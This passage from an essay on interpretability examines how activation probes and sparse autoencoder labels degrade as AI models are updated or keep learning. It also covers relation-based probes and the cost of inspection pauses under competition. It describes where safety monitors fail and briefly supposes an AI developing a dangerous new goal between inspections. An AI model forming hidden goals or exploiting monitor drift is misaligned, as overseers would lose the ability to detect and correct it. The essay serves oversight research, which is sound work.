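How neurons drift also affects how much relabeling is needed. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, found that drift in mouse parietal and visual cortex doesn't look like an accumulation of many small random steps. They also showed that a decoder can stay accurate for longer if drift comes in abrupt jumps that affect only a few cells at a time. If 1 percent of the nodes in Byrnes's graph jumped each day and the others stayed still, a labeling program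 would have to replace 100,000 of its 10 million labels daily.

### Probes and features after further training

Researchers can test this more directly in language models by labeling one, training it further and checking the labels again. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, did this with probes that detect harmful requests, private information, high stakes or prompts that a model should refuse. A probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random example of its target above a random non-example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

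Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the score by at least 0.05 in about 2 percent of tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a narrower set of examples, lowered it that much in 43 to 54 percent of tests. Probes for private information were the most fragile. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was still there but in a different direction. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labeled examples, by realigning the updated model's activity with the original's. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

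Fine-tuning can change which sparse autoencoder features are active even when the model's overall activity changes little. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model on several tasks and examined it with autoencoders trained on the original model. After 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, the activity in a late layer had a similarity of 0.96 to the original activity, where 1 means the same direction, but the similarity between the lists of active features was only 0.56. This can happen because these autoencoders set a feature to zero when it falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 1, for example, a small drop from 1.05 to 0.95 switches the feature off.

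Chopra's result means the updated model used a different mix of labeled features, which doesn't make the labels wrong. An autoencoder can also remain useful after an update. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested one on the Gemma model it was trained on and on the chat version. Replacing each model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the prediction error by 0.863 in the original and 0.886 in the chat version.

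Some probes even keep working through much of a model's main training. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), probes from step 200,000 still scored about 0.75 on the finished model, though they predicted how well the model would perform, not which concepts it was using. Another kind of probe, which depended more on the exact weights, dropped from 0.67 to 0.56.

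Researchers who train a new autoencoder after every update also have to match its features to the old ones, which is error-prone because the two sets only partly overlap. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) avoid this problem by training a single dictionary of features on several saved versions of a model. Each feature keeps its number while its direction changes, so people could name it once and track it across versions. But the researchers had all the versions before they began, and with an AI that never stopped learning, they would have to keep extending the dictionary.

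Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, built probes that depend on relations instead of directions. They chose several hundred reference examples, called anchors, and described any new example by the angle between its activity and that of each anchor:

angle = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖))

In the maze example, the angle between A and C is about 58 degrees in both weeks, so a probe that reads angles would still work after the two neurons swapped roles. Bakker and Louizos moved such probes from one language model to a completely different one, and the probes kept on average at least 85 percent of their advantage over guessing. They also held up better than ordinary probes when a model was updated. Transfer lowered the score from 0.89 to about 0.73 on one set of trivia questions but barely changed it on another.

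Anchors would suit an AI that changes constantly, because its makers would only need to show it the same examples again. Showing it 300 anchors at five a second would take one minute. This would keep existing probes working, but it would not reveal a concept the AI had formed since the last check.

### Fixed weights and identical copies

A transformer is easier to keep labeled because its weights normally stay fixed between updates. If a user tells a chatbot their name, the name affects the model's activity for the rest of the conversation but doesn't change the weights. A company therefore has to label each version only once. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have no division between training and use. It would learn a name by changing its connections, as he thinks a person does.

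If a company labeled one AI by hand and then made 100,000 copies, the 83 years of work would come to 100 minutes per copy, though the labels would stop fitting once the copies had learned different things. To keep the labels valid for longer, the company could stop the copies from learning on the job, collect their experiences and release one updated version each week. But then a copy couldn't build on what it had experienced until the next release, and Byrnes considers continual learning, or something with similar effects, essential for AGI.

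Engineers could also inspect an AI without pausing it by freezing a copy and studying that while the original kept working. At five edits a second, the original would be 18,000 edits ahead after an hour and about 2 million ahead after a week of 16-hour days. That delay would hardly matter for a concept as settled as "tire", but it would matter much more if the AI developed a dangerous new goal the day after the engineers made the copy.

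### Pauses and competitors

Byrnes is right that a more readable model would still face all four problems, but readability affects how large they are. Suppose that a cortex-like model took a tenth as long to label as a transformer of similar ability. This would make little practical difference with human inspectors, because 100,000 separately learning AIs would still need 6 million of them. With automated inspectors, each AI would need 20 instead of 200, and that could determine whether a company was willing to pay for them.

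The time lost to pausing depends on readability in the same way. If an inspection takes one hour out of every 24, the AI loses about 4 percent of its working time. If each day of work requires a week of inspection, it loses 87.5 percent. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival that never pauses, and both make equally fast progress whenever their AIs are running. The company would lose its lead in 12 years with the one-hour inspections and in about seven months with the week-long ones. AIs that sped up AI research could shorten both times.

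The competition objection is still mainly about incentives. A company might skip inspections of even a perfectly readable AI if they cost more than it expected to gain, while a company with no rivals could spend years studying an opaque one. Inspection can also pay for itself by exposing faults such as Claude's unexpected answers in Russian, since customers might well prefer a product without those faults.

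Governments could change these incentives by requiring every company to inspect its AIs, so that careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage. In 2026, Forch proposed going further, with a collective embargo on superintelligence research that would still allow human-level AI. Either approach would have to cover companies in other countries, and regulators would need to be able to detect violations. They would also have to define what counts as an inspection, because otherwise a company could run a labeling program every night and never read the results.
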